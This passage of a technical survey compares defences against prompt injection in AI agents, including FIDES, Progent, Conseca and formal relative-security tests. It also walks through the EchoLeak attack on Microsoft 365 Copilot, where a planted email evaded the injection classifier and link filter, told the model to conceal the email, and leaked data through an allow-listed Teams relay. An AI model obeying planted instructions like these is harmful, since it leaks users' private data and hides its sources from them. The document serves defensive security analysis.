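The sender still controls whether a meeting appears and what it says, but cannot make the planner do anything else.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy lets a value through because its type is narrow, nobody can tell from that run whether the value was the harmless answer the designers intended or a leak in the same form. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their tests, so they did not measure how much utility the exception adds or how much an attacker could gain from it.

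Another approach is to make the labels less pessimistic. *RTBAS* (2025) uses a model, or an analysis of the acting model's attention, to select the parts of the context that matter for the next step. It removes the rest and passes on only the labels of the selected parts. If the selection is wrong, the model lacks something it needed, but the removed text cannot leak through its answer. *RTBAS* reports that it stopped every attack on AgentDojo that violated its policies, with a utility loss of less than 2%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These labels would no longer give a definite yes or no, so somebody would have to decide how much leakage to accept.

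The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* still lists how to relax labels safely as an open problem, and describes systems built on variables as adding considerable delay. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES for speed, and each question to the second model adds another turn.

### Two runs with different secrets

The security property that FIDES enforces is called explicit secrecy, and it compares what an outsider would see in two cases. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data the agent's tools can reach. They agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets, so an outsider who sees only public data cannot distinguish them. This is written d₁ ≈ d₂. Suppose that the agent runs on d₁, and let g be the combined effect of the steps it takes. Explicit secrecy requires that

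if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The same steps must therefore look the same to an outsider whatever secrets the data contains. In Ana's example, d₂ could be a mailbox in which Ben's email gives different prices. Forwarding Ben's email to Dora would violate the property because the prices she saw would depend on which mailbox was used.

The comparison keeps the steps fixed, so it doesn't cover secrets that change which steps the agent takes. When a secret leaks this way, the leak is called an implicit flow. Suppose an agent reads a confidential board paper and publishes a prepared notice only if the board has approved a merger. The notice is stored in a variable with a public label, so the reader rule allows the agent to publish it. Anyone who knows the condition and sees the notice can infer that the board approved the merger.

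A stronger property, noninterference, would require the outsider's whole view to be the same, including which calls happen. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because after reading any secret the agent could hardly use a tool whose effects outsiders can see. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, make the same compromise. Their security model also excludes timing and the size of network messages.

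Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for LLMbda, their programming language for agents. Their proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task, whereas the guarantee for FIDES applies to one fixed agent loop. Information can still leak through whether a run finishes, which their theorem does not rule out.

### Leakage through denials

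A monitor can create an implicit flow when it blocks a call. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, gives the example of an attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read a protected password file. The monitor denies the request. If the error message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists. The agent then follows a planted instruction to email this fact to the attacker. No protected data entered the context, so the email carries no secret label.

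Learning that one file exists may not help an attacker much, but the attacker can have the agent try many names and report which attempts the monitor denied. From the results, the attacker could learn which resources a company has and how it protects them.

Whether FIDES would stop this email depends on its policy. The planted text has already made the context untrusted, so a rule that requires a trusted context would block the message. The reader rule alone would allow it if the attacker was allowed to read everything in the context, for example if the only document there was the attacker's own email. A company can also keep some of the information from the agent by returning the same error for missing and protected files.

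Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor addresses the problem by recording the calls it blocks in a graph, along with other tool calls and the data they returned. It links each denial to the next tool call and blocks that call too, because nobody can observe whether the denial influenced the model.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three constructed attacks. The first was the password-file example. In the second, the agent passed untrusted text through a formatting tool before emailing it. In the third, it used an untrusted address from a contact record whose other fields were trusted. The monitor blocked all three attacks, while a baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all.

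This evaluation was small and did not use a language model. Its baseline was also much weaker than FIDES, which passes labels through intermediate tools and can label fields separately, so only the first attack concerns a gap in FIDES's approach.

The rule about denials is also crude. Chinaei acknowledges that it can block harmless calls and miss a leak that takes several further steps, but does not measure how often either happens. Taken literally, the published algorithm would prevent the agent from recovering after a denial, because blocking the next call counts as a new denial, which blocks the call after it. The implementation may avoid this, but only tests on real tasks would show whether the agent remains usable.

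### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with every attack in the same setting. The attacks named the tools that the agent should misuse. Without policies, an ordinary GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases and FIDES did so in 21. Those 21 were possible because the FIDES planner could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. With policies on, neither agent carried out the attacker's goal in any case.

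AgentDojo initially counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the researchers examined them, found no violation, and corrected the count to zero. In some cases a policy had blocked the call, and in others the policies permitted the action, such as sending a message to people already entitled to its contents.

The next table shows the share of user tasks completed without attacks, as a simple average over the four settings:

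| Agent | Policies | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues' main claim is that FIDES has a higher completion rate than a basic agent under the same policies, by 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES's completion rate is 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. With o1, about 6 of the 23 points come from the difficulty of working with variables and the other 17 from the policies.

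A better model can reduce the first loss but has less effect on the second. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the planner to read data, often untrusted, before choosing its actions, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The policies are meant to block many of these tasks. If FIDES completed none of these tasks and all the others, it would score about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With o1 it scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so a more capable planner could gain little under those policies.

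The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. The zero in the attack results therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not that a company would label its data correctly.

The policy for sending email was also looser than the combined rules described above. It allowed an email if either the recipients were permitted or the context was trusted, and it ignored the labels of the call's arguments when checking the context. This appears to allow the attack on Bob's document that CaMeL was designed to stop. The planner could pass the false address to the email tool in a variable without reading it, so the context would still be trusted and the policy would allow the email. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter version that also requires the recipient's address to be trusted. Like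 Willison's simpler rule, it would stop the attack but also block emails to Bob's real address.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also built FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve many actions, while a benchmark lets the unprotected agent proceed as if the user had approved everything. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent could complete without any approval. An ordinary o3-mini agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. FIDES, which asked only when a call violated a policy, completed 50.1%.

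Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted document, which makes the document trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

Fewer requests may help users pay attention to each one, but an endorsement also makes a single mistake more serious. If a user endorses an email without noticing a planted line, the integrity check no longer applies to anything the agent does because of that line. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

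### The first labels

All of these guarantees depend on labels that somebody has to assign. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. If the sender has shared the email more widely, this set is too small and FIDES blocks legitimate messages. A set that is too large is more dangerous. If Ben's email is labelled as public, FIDES will allow the agent to send the prices to Dora every time, and no later check will correct the error. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. The detector would then be part of the trusted base, and an attacker who fooled it would also get past the integrity rule.

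Developers outside the research group now face these choices. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It gives the example of an agent that reads a public bug report on GitHub containing planted instructions to post the contents of a file of secrets as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but its contents are labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

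The product's labels are coarser than those in the research paper. Microsoft lists three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. Levels are easier to assign, but they cannot specify that Ben may read a document and Dora may not. To enforce that distinction, a tool that accepts private data would also need to check who will receive it.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as trusted and public, even if it contains an attacker's text or private data. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should be untrusted by default. The stricter setting would expose forgotten labels sooner, but it would also increase label creep until developers added the missing labels.

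## Progent: rules checked at every tool call

FIDES can only enforce labels that somebody has assigned. Progent uses no labels and checks only the name of the tool being called and the arguments the model has filled in. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In its automated form, however, a language model writes the rules for each task and can propose looser ones after reading untrusted text. Later tests by other researchers also found that Progent blocks a lot of legitimate work.

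### A rule for email recipients

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and may set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. Suppose that Ana asks her agent to email Ben a summary of the week's messages. In a notation close to the paper's, the rule for the email tool could be:

```
allow send_email when to == "ben@company.example"
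```

The model then makes two calls:

1. It calls `send_email` with Ben's address and the summary. Progent first looks for rules that forbid the call and finds none. It then tests the rule above, the address matches, and the email goes out.
2. Dora's planted instruction leads the model to call `send_email` with her address and a copy of everything the agent has read. The condition fails, and no other rule applies. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, so Dora receives nothing. The model gets an error message with a reminder of Ana's request and can carry on with the task.

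The rule restricts only the arguments it mentions. If the email tool has a separate field for copies, the rule needs a condition on that field too, or the agent could put Dora's address there.

Progent also does not track where the text of the email came from. If Dora's instruction made the model send Ben the payroll, this rule would allow it, whereas FIDES would block the email unless Ben was a permitted reader. A rule could search the text for forbidden words, but encoding the text would bypass the search, as it bypassed Rahman and Kim's literal check. Narisetty and colleagues consider whether a monitor of this kind could also track sources. The obstacle is that the monitor has access only to calls and results, which do not show how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

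An attacker can also use a call that the task needs. If Ana had asked the agent to post the summary in a public channel, planted text could have led the model to include confidential prices in it. Shi and colleagues say Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the task's own permissions and attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

### Adding the check to an existing agent

Progent can work as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the services it connects to. The user changes the addresses at which the agent reaches its model and tools, without changing the agent's code, so this could work even for a product whose code is secret. In contrast, CaMeL replaces the way an agent plans, and FIDES requires a special planner.

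The proxy cannot check the agent's built-in tools if their calls don't pass through it. If such a tool can open a network connection, it is an unchecked sink, and the system fails Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked. Developers who can edit the agent can instead add Progent as a library, which takes a few lines of code and covers built-in tools too. Shi and colleagues used either the proxy or the library on each of four existing agent frameworks and products, and attack success fell to around 1% in each.

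### A model that writes the rules

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request that a general assistant might receive, so Progent uses a language model to write them. Before the agent starts, the model writes an initial policy based on the user's request and the tool descriptions. It has not yet read any untrusted text, but it may have too little information to cover the whole task.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to the user's Slack account. A fixed policy would stop the agent at this point.

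Progent therefore lets the model propose changes during the task. The model first decides whether a tool call might require a new policy, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it writes the new policy with the result in view, including any text an attacker has planted. A solver, which is ordinary software that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

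A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

| What the agent has just read | Change the model may propose | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list of tasks | Allow reading emails and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
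| The user's Slack name | Limit Slack posts to that name | Automatic |
| A planted line asking for the inbox to go to Eve | Allow an email to Eve | Needs approval |

The solver detects that Alice's list and Eve's line both call for wider permissions, but it cannot tell which of them the user would want. Somebody or something else has to decide, and the choice determines what belongs to the trusted base:

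- If Progent approves every expansion, the model that proposes changes is in the trusted base. An attacker who fools it obtains the permission, and the deterministic check then enforces a rule that the attacker helped to write.
- If a person decides, that person is in the trusted base, with the usual risk of approving requests out of habit. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.
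- If Progent refuses every expansion, planted text cannot add a permission. The model that wrote the initial policy can still have made a mistake, and tasks like Alice's will fail.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about the update step, which may relax the rules when a tool returns an attacker's text. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver rejects the change.

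Automatic narrowing keeps the set of allowed calls from growing, but the calls that remain may still be the wrong ones. After the agent reads Alice's list, the policy allows Slack posts to anyone. If an attacker could supply a false Slack name at that point, the model might change the policy to allow posts only to the attacker's account, and Progent would accept the change because it removes permissions.

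### Hand-written limits and Conseca

A company can prevent the model's most dangerous mistakes by writing some rules itself. Progent applies these fixed rules before the model's rules, and no later change can permit a call they forbid. For example, a company could forbid all email to addresses outside its domain. Dora would then receive nothing, even if the model had been fooled. This rule can't distinguish Ben from his colleagues, so the model's rules would still have to do that.

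Fixed rules that allow a call also take precedence. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used them to allow non-sensitive tools that only read data. A company that copied this approach would have to examine each read-only tool, because a tool that fetches web pages only reads data but is also a sink.

Conseca, a prototype from Google, still uses a model to write the policy but restricts what that model may read. The model writes one policy for each task, using the user's request and information the developer has declared trustworthy (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*). In the prototype, this information includes file names and the email addresses in the user's mailbox, but not the text of emails. The policy stays fixed during the task, so an instruction in an email cannot loosen it. Trusted information still needs care, because a stranger who sends an email chooses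 the sender's address and may choose the name of an attachment that the agent later saves.

Without any policy, Tsai and Bagdasarian's agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. For their security test, they planted a single email that asked for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy written in advance cannot predict which actions such a request will need.

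Conseca attaches an explanation to each rule so that people can review it, but reviewers must read the rule too. According to the explanation in the paper's own example, replies are limited to users on the work email list. But the printed pattern only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so a deterministic check would also accept "eve@work.com.attacker.example" every time. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler notation for future versions because such patterns are complex.

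### Results with GPT-4o

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of the rules. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that merely steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Attack success on the rest depended on how Progent handled changes to the policy:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes on, every expansion refused | Below 1.0% |
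| Changes on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The published 1.0% comes from the setting in which Progent approves everything, meant to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore did not contribute to that figure, which is low because GPT-4o rarely wrote a rule that let an attack through. Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, probably because an attacker's goal usually requires a tool or a recipient that the user's task does not. The 0% figure depends on the assumption that a reviewer would notice a malicious address.

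On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero because their author knew which tools to trust.

Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

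Shi and colleagues then attacked the rule-writing model directly. They planted instructions to allow all tools, planted requests to permit the call the attacker needed, and used an automated search for effective wordings. Even when every expansion was approved, attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues give the range as roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

### A reproduction on a small model

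In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, as both agent and rule writer. They combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with all the attacks for that setting, and ran each combination three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine, pre-authorised step so that the rule writer would add it to the policy.

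| Setting | Attack success, undefended | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced attack success about sixfold. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, though not necessarily because the rules withstood it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, aimed at the rule writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the adaptive attack did better. They describe the 1.8-point rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). Three runs are still too few to establish a real difference.

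The undefended model ignored every injection in the workspace tasks. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the planted text had reached it. In one task, the user asked how many appointments there were on 15 May. A calendar entry contained an instruction to find a security code in the inbox, email it to a stranger and delete the message. The model read the entry and listed the three appointments. It could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so lack of ability explains only some of the failed attacks. The researchers suggest that a small model that is reading and summarising tends to keep doing so. In banking and Slack, the user's own tasks involve sending money or messages, so an extra action fits in more easily.

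Workspace therefore provides no evidence about Progent's security. Excluding workspace, the average attack success rates are 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack. In workspace, Progent halved the number of completed tasks, even though there were no successful attacks to prevent. Across the three settings, the defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, because the model wrote a policy for each task and considered changing it after each tool call.

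Some of the tasks may have been lost because a small model wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues found little loss of utility on AgentDojo when GPT-4o wrote them, and a 7-billion-parameter model is more likely to omit a tool that the task needs.

This evidence comes from one weak model and one hand-written attack template, and the small variation between runs shows only that the results are repeatable. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an optimised attack, or one confined to actions that the policy already allows. They work for a company whose security tools use this type of defence, so they have a commercial interest in its success, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. They call the evidence preliminary. Their adaptive result is not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues for trained and prompted defences, because Nasr's attackers searched much harder.

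### Tasks that change along the way

On AgentDojo, a defence can easily restrict an agent early without losing many tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. The paper's own benchmark has 560 injection cases and 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require such revisions. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and offer about 33 tools, compared with 20.

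Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, when the agent makes a large payment, the bank may reply that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent then has to find the code in the inbox and enter it. A policy written from the words "buy a new lamp" might not allow the agent to read email.

Li and colleagues tested Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT. DRIFT, described in *DRIFT* (2025), also has a model write constraints in advance, but uses a second check during the task to decide whether to allow departures from them. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the attack success rate.

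| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% / 0.9% | 16.7% / 0.2% | 28.3% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

With GPT-4o, Progent completed four of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended agent. Li and colleagues found that the rule writer struggled to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Progent's update rule may contribute, because a mistaken narrowing takes effect automatically, while restoring the lost permission counts as an expansion.

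The attack success rates are low partly because the defences block work, and an agent that stops early may never read the planted text. CaMeL is the extreme case, with no completed tasks and no successful attacks on any of the 12 models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. If Li and colleagues tested CaMeL without those policies, the zeros are weaker evidence about its design. DRIFT did best of the three on these models, but some of AgentDyn's creators also built DRIFT.

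Progent's trade-off was particularly poor for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reduced the number of successful attacks from five to one out of 560, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks from 43 to 10. These attacks used a well-known template that was probably in newer models' training data. Attacks tailored to the scenarios succeeded against the undefended model 3.0% of the time, and Li and colleagues accept that even these are weak by the standards of current models. The comparison therefore understates what a monitor could prevent, but the drop in completed tasks affects every user, including those who are never attacked.

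A policy aimed only at exfiltration could be less restrictive. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the bank's message and the planted calendar entry both direct the agent to a code in the inbox, so a rule about reading email would allow both or block both. A rule about where the code may go can let the agent enter it on the bank's page but forbid emailing it to a stranger.

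## EchoLeak: a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak that passed existing filters

A rule about where data may go protects the data only if it covers every way out and the permitted destinations don't pass the data on. In early 2025, the rules in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, met neither condition. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an email from a stranger could make Copilot put private data in the address of an image. The user's browser requested the image without a click, and a Microsoft server forwarded the request to the attacker. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak. It got past a detector and two deterministic checks outside the model.

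### From an email to an image request

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, then copying relevant passages into the context window. Only employees can query it, but anyone can email an employee. The attack ran as follows, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*:

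1. The attacker sends an email that contains planted instructions.
2. The user later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer with an image in it. The image's address contains the most sensitive data in the context.
4. The browser displays the answer and requests the image automatically.
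5. The request goes to a permitted Microsoft host, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

"Zero-click" means the user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in the answer, but they must still ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a success rate.

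The email also included an instruction to its reader not to mention it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public information, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral also point out that Copilot could not send email by itself. The data left when the browser displayed the answer, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would not have detected the leak.

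In a blog post on the day of the disclosure, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of the familiar leaks through images and links. Ravia argues that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source, or could extract only limited kinds of data. EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files.

### Dates, severity and customers

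Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both disclosed the flaw on 11 June, when it was publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the components of both ratings. In both, the attack required no privileges and no action by the user, and it seriously compromised confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on data integrity.

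SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that Aim Labs knew of none. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft for this, because only Microsoft can inspect the records of the services the attack passed through. On the available evidence, EchoLeak worked against a real product, but only the researchers carried it out.

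### The injection detector

Microsoft used a classifier to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. The classifier judged whether incoming text looked like an attempt to instruct an AI system, so it could not guarantee that it would catch every planted instruction.

The researchers evaded the filter by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ordinary business emails also ask people to compile information or leave something out, so wording alone is a poor guide to whether such a request is an attack. Rahman and Kim found a similar weakness in GPT-4o's refusal, which failed when they presented a leak as routine work.

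Ravia says such emails are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and notes that realistic training examples are scarce. Aim offers its own protection against this type of attack, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing detectors fall short.

### The removal of external links

Copilot's software removed links to external addresses from an answer before the user could click them. This check was deterministic and ran outside the model. It searched for links written in the usual notation of Markdown, the plain-text format Copilot uses for its answers.

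The filter did not recognise some of Markdown's other notations for links. The program that displayed the answer did, so it turned the attacker's text into a working link. The filter also missed some notations for images.

This is incomplete mediation because some links reached the user without an effective check. Microsoft could have closed the gap by converting the answer into its final form before checking every address in it, so that the filter and the display used the same definition of a link.

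With this gap alone, the attacker still needed the user to click. An image needed no click because browsers load images automatically, but the image's address also had to satisfy a separate rule in the browser.

### The rule on image hosts

Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which restricts what the browser can load and from where. Its image rule was a deterministic allow-list of destinations that the model could not change. When the researchers tried to load an image directly from a server outside the list, the browser blocked it.

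The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, 11 of them wildcards that allow every subdomain. One covers SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites, where an attacker can set up a site. Nearly all the others are Microsoft's own hosts.

The researchers searched the permitted hosts for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation.

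The browser checked the host in the image's address against the list, and the Teams host was on it. The rest of the address contained the attacker's own address and the private data. The Teams service then made a second request, to the attacker's server. The browser's rule could not stop this request because the browser did not make it.

Lan and colleagues had noted that allow-lists are weak against trusted sites that forward requests. In EchoLeak, Microsoft wrote the allow-list and also ran the site that forwarded the data.

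### What the deterministic checks lacked

The link filter did not cover every link. The browser applied the image rule to every image, which met Anderson's first requirement, but the rule allowed a host that could send data anywhere. Once the researchers had found both gaps, the chance that the checks would admit the call was 1 in the two-factor formula. Only retrieval, the detector and the model's compliance remained uncertain.

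So neither check was an adequate reference monitor, although both were deterministic and ran outside the model. An allow-list also makes every service on a listed host part of the trusted base. If someone adds a forwarding feature to one of those hosts, the list becomes unsafe even though nobody has edited it.

The image rule still made the attack harder, because the researchers had to search Microsoft's services for a relay. Removing that relay also stops every attack email that depends on it.

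### Which change would have closed the path

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and that new options can exclude external messages from some answers. Removing web addresses from an email makes the attack harder, but an attacker might describe an address in words and have the model assemble it. A check on outgoing requests does not depend on how the address entered the context.

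If the browser had never automatically loaded images from addresses written by the model, the zero-click leak would have failed regardless of which hosts were on the allowlist. This change is also the easiest to verify. However, Copilot's answers would lose some images, and an attacker could still try to get the user to click a link until Microsoft repaired the link filter.

Removing the Teams host from the list of allowed hosts would have stopped the final version of the attack, but not the version that used SharePoint and an invitation. A safe list would include only hosts that neither forward requests nor let an attacker read their records. Somebody would have to check this for every service on every host, and check again as the services changed.

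Reddy and Gujral also suggest a proxy that loads only images whose addresses carry a valid signature. This could work if trusted software signed each complete address before the model could add private data to it. A proxy that signed whatever address appeared in an answer would provide no protection.

FIDES labels data with who may read it, and would allow Copilot to display the answer because the user may read the internal documents behind it. To stop the leak, the system would have to treat an image request as a separate message and check who could receive it. If the policy counted every Microsoft host as an authorised reader, the data would still escape through Teams.

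A stricter rule could block all image requests once the email had made the context untrusted. This would have stopped EchoLeak without anyone having to identify the relay, but answers based on outside email would also lose their images.

Stopping automatic fetching is the most dependable of these changes for this path. Labels could protect more routes, including links and email, but only if the system checks each route and identifies the recipients correctly.

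Reddy and Gujral conclude that no single measure is enough, yet in their table they list four as stopping the zero-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict image rule, a signed proxy and human approval. They did not test any of the four, so these ratings are expectations. In the same table, they rate a default of using only internal sources as ineffective against the zero-click leak, but they write in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders never inform answers about internal projects. The claim in the text is more convincing, because without those emails the planted instructions would never reach the model. Several layers of defence are still useful, since any one of them may have an undiscovered gap.

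### Comparing the agent with one that only follows the plan

Formal methods can test whether such a design leaks, without needing a separate policy for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same monitor and plan. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request before either agent reads untrusted text. The reference agent also reads that text as data but never obeys instructions in it.

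The test concerns pairs of runs. Let a(r) be the text the attacker supplies in run r, and o(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ with different secrets form a leak if

a(r₁) = a(r₂) and o(r₁) ≠ o(r₂).

The attacker supplied the same text both times, so the different observations help the attacker tell the secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair, the reference agent has two runs v₁ and v₂ with the same two secrets and

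a(v₁) = a(v₂) and o(v₁) ≠ o(v₂).

The attacker's text may differ between the reference runs and the real ones. Unlike the two-run secrecy property that FIDES enforces, this test accepts any disclosure that the user's task already allows.

For example, suppose a user tells an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If planted text makes the assistant send the calendar, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed, so the assistant passes. It fails if the planted text also makes it send a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

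### Why EchoLeak fails the secrecy test

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a companion paper from the same month, applies this test to a simplified model of EchoLeak. Suppose a private document gives a price of 40 in one run and 50 in another, while the attacker's email stays the same. The real agent requests an image whose address contains 40 in the first run and 50 in the second.

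The reference agent may also display an image, but it takes the address from the email and never adds data from the document. It therefore requests the same image in both runs, whatever email the attacker sends, so it cannot reproduce the leak and EchoLeak fails.

Adding the domain allow-list does not change the result. The addresses containing 40 and 50 have the same permitted host, so the list allows both requests, and the relay delivers both to the attacker. Without the list, the requests could go directly to the attacker and would still differ. This result applies to a list that includes a relay, as Microsoft's did, and does not show that every allow-list would fail.

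An allowlist of complete addresses leaves less room for data than an allowlist of hosts. One of Dongol's example agents is allowed to fetch only one fixed address, with no data attached, and it passes the secrecy test. An injection could still make the agent fetch that address only when a secret has a certain value, so whether the agent makes the request would reveal one bit. The standard test misses this leak because it compares only runs in which the same number of requests reach the attacker between reads. A version that also considers the timing of each step detects it.

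### Harmful actions without a leak, and the reverse

The companion paper adds an integrity test called relative integrity. When an attacker can change what the real agent does, the reference agent must be able to perform the same actions in the same order, with the same trusted inputs. The attacker may again supply different text to the reference agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. An instruction in the invoice to change the payee succeeds, because an invoice naming the other payee would have had the same effect, but an instruction to make an additional payment fails because the plan contains only one payment.

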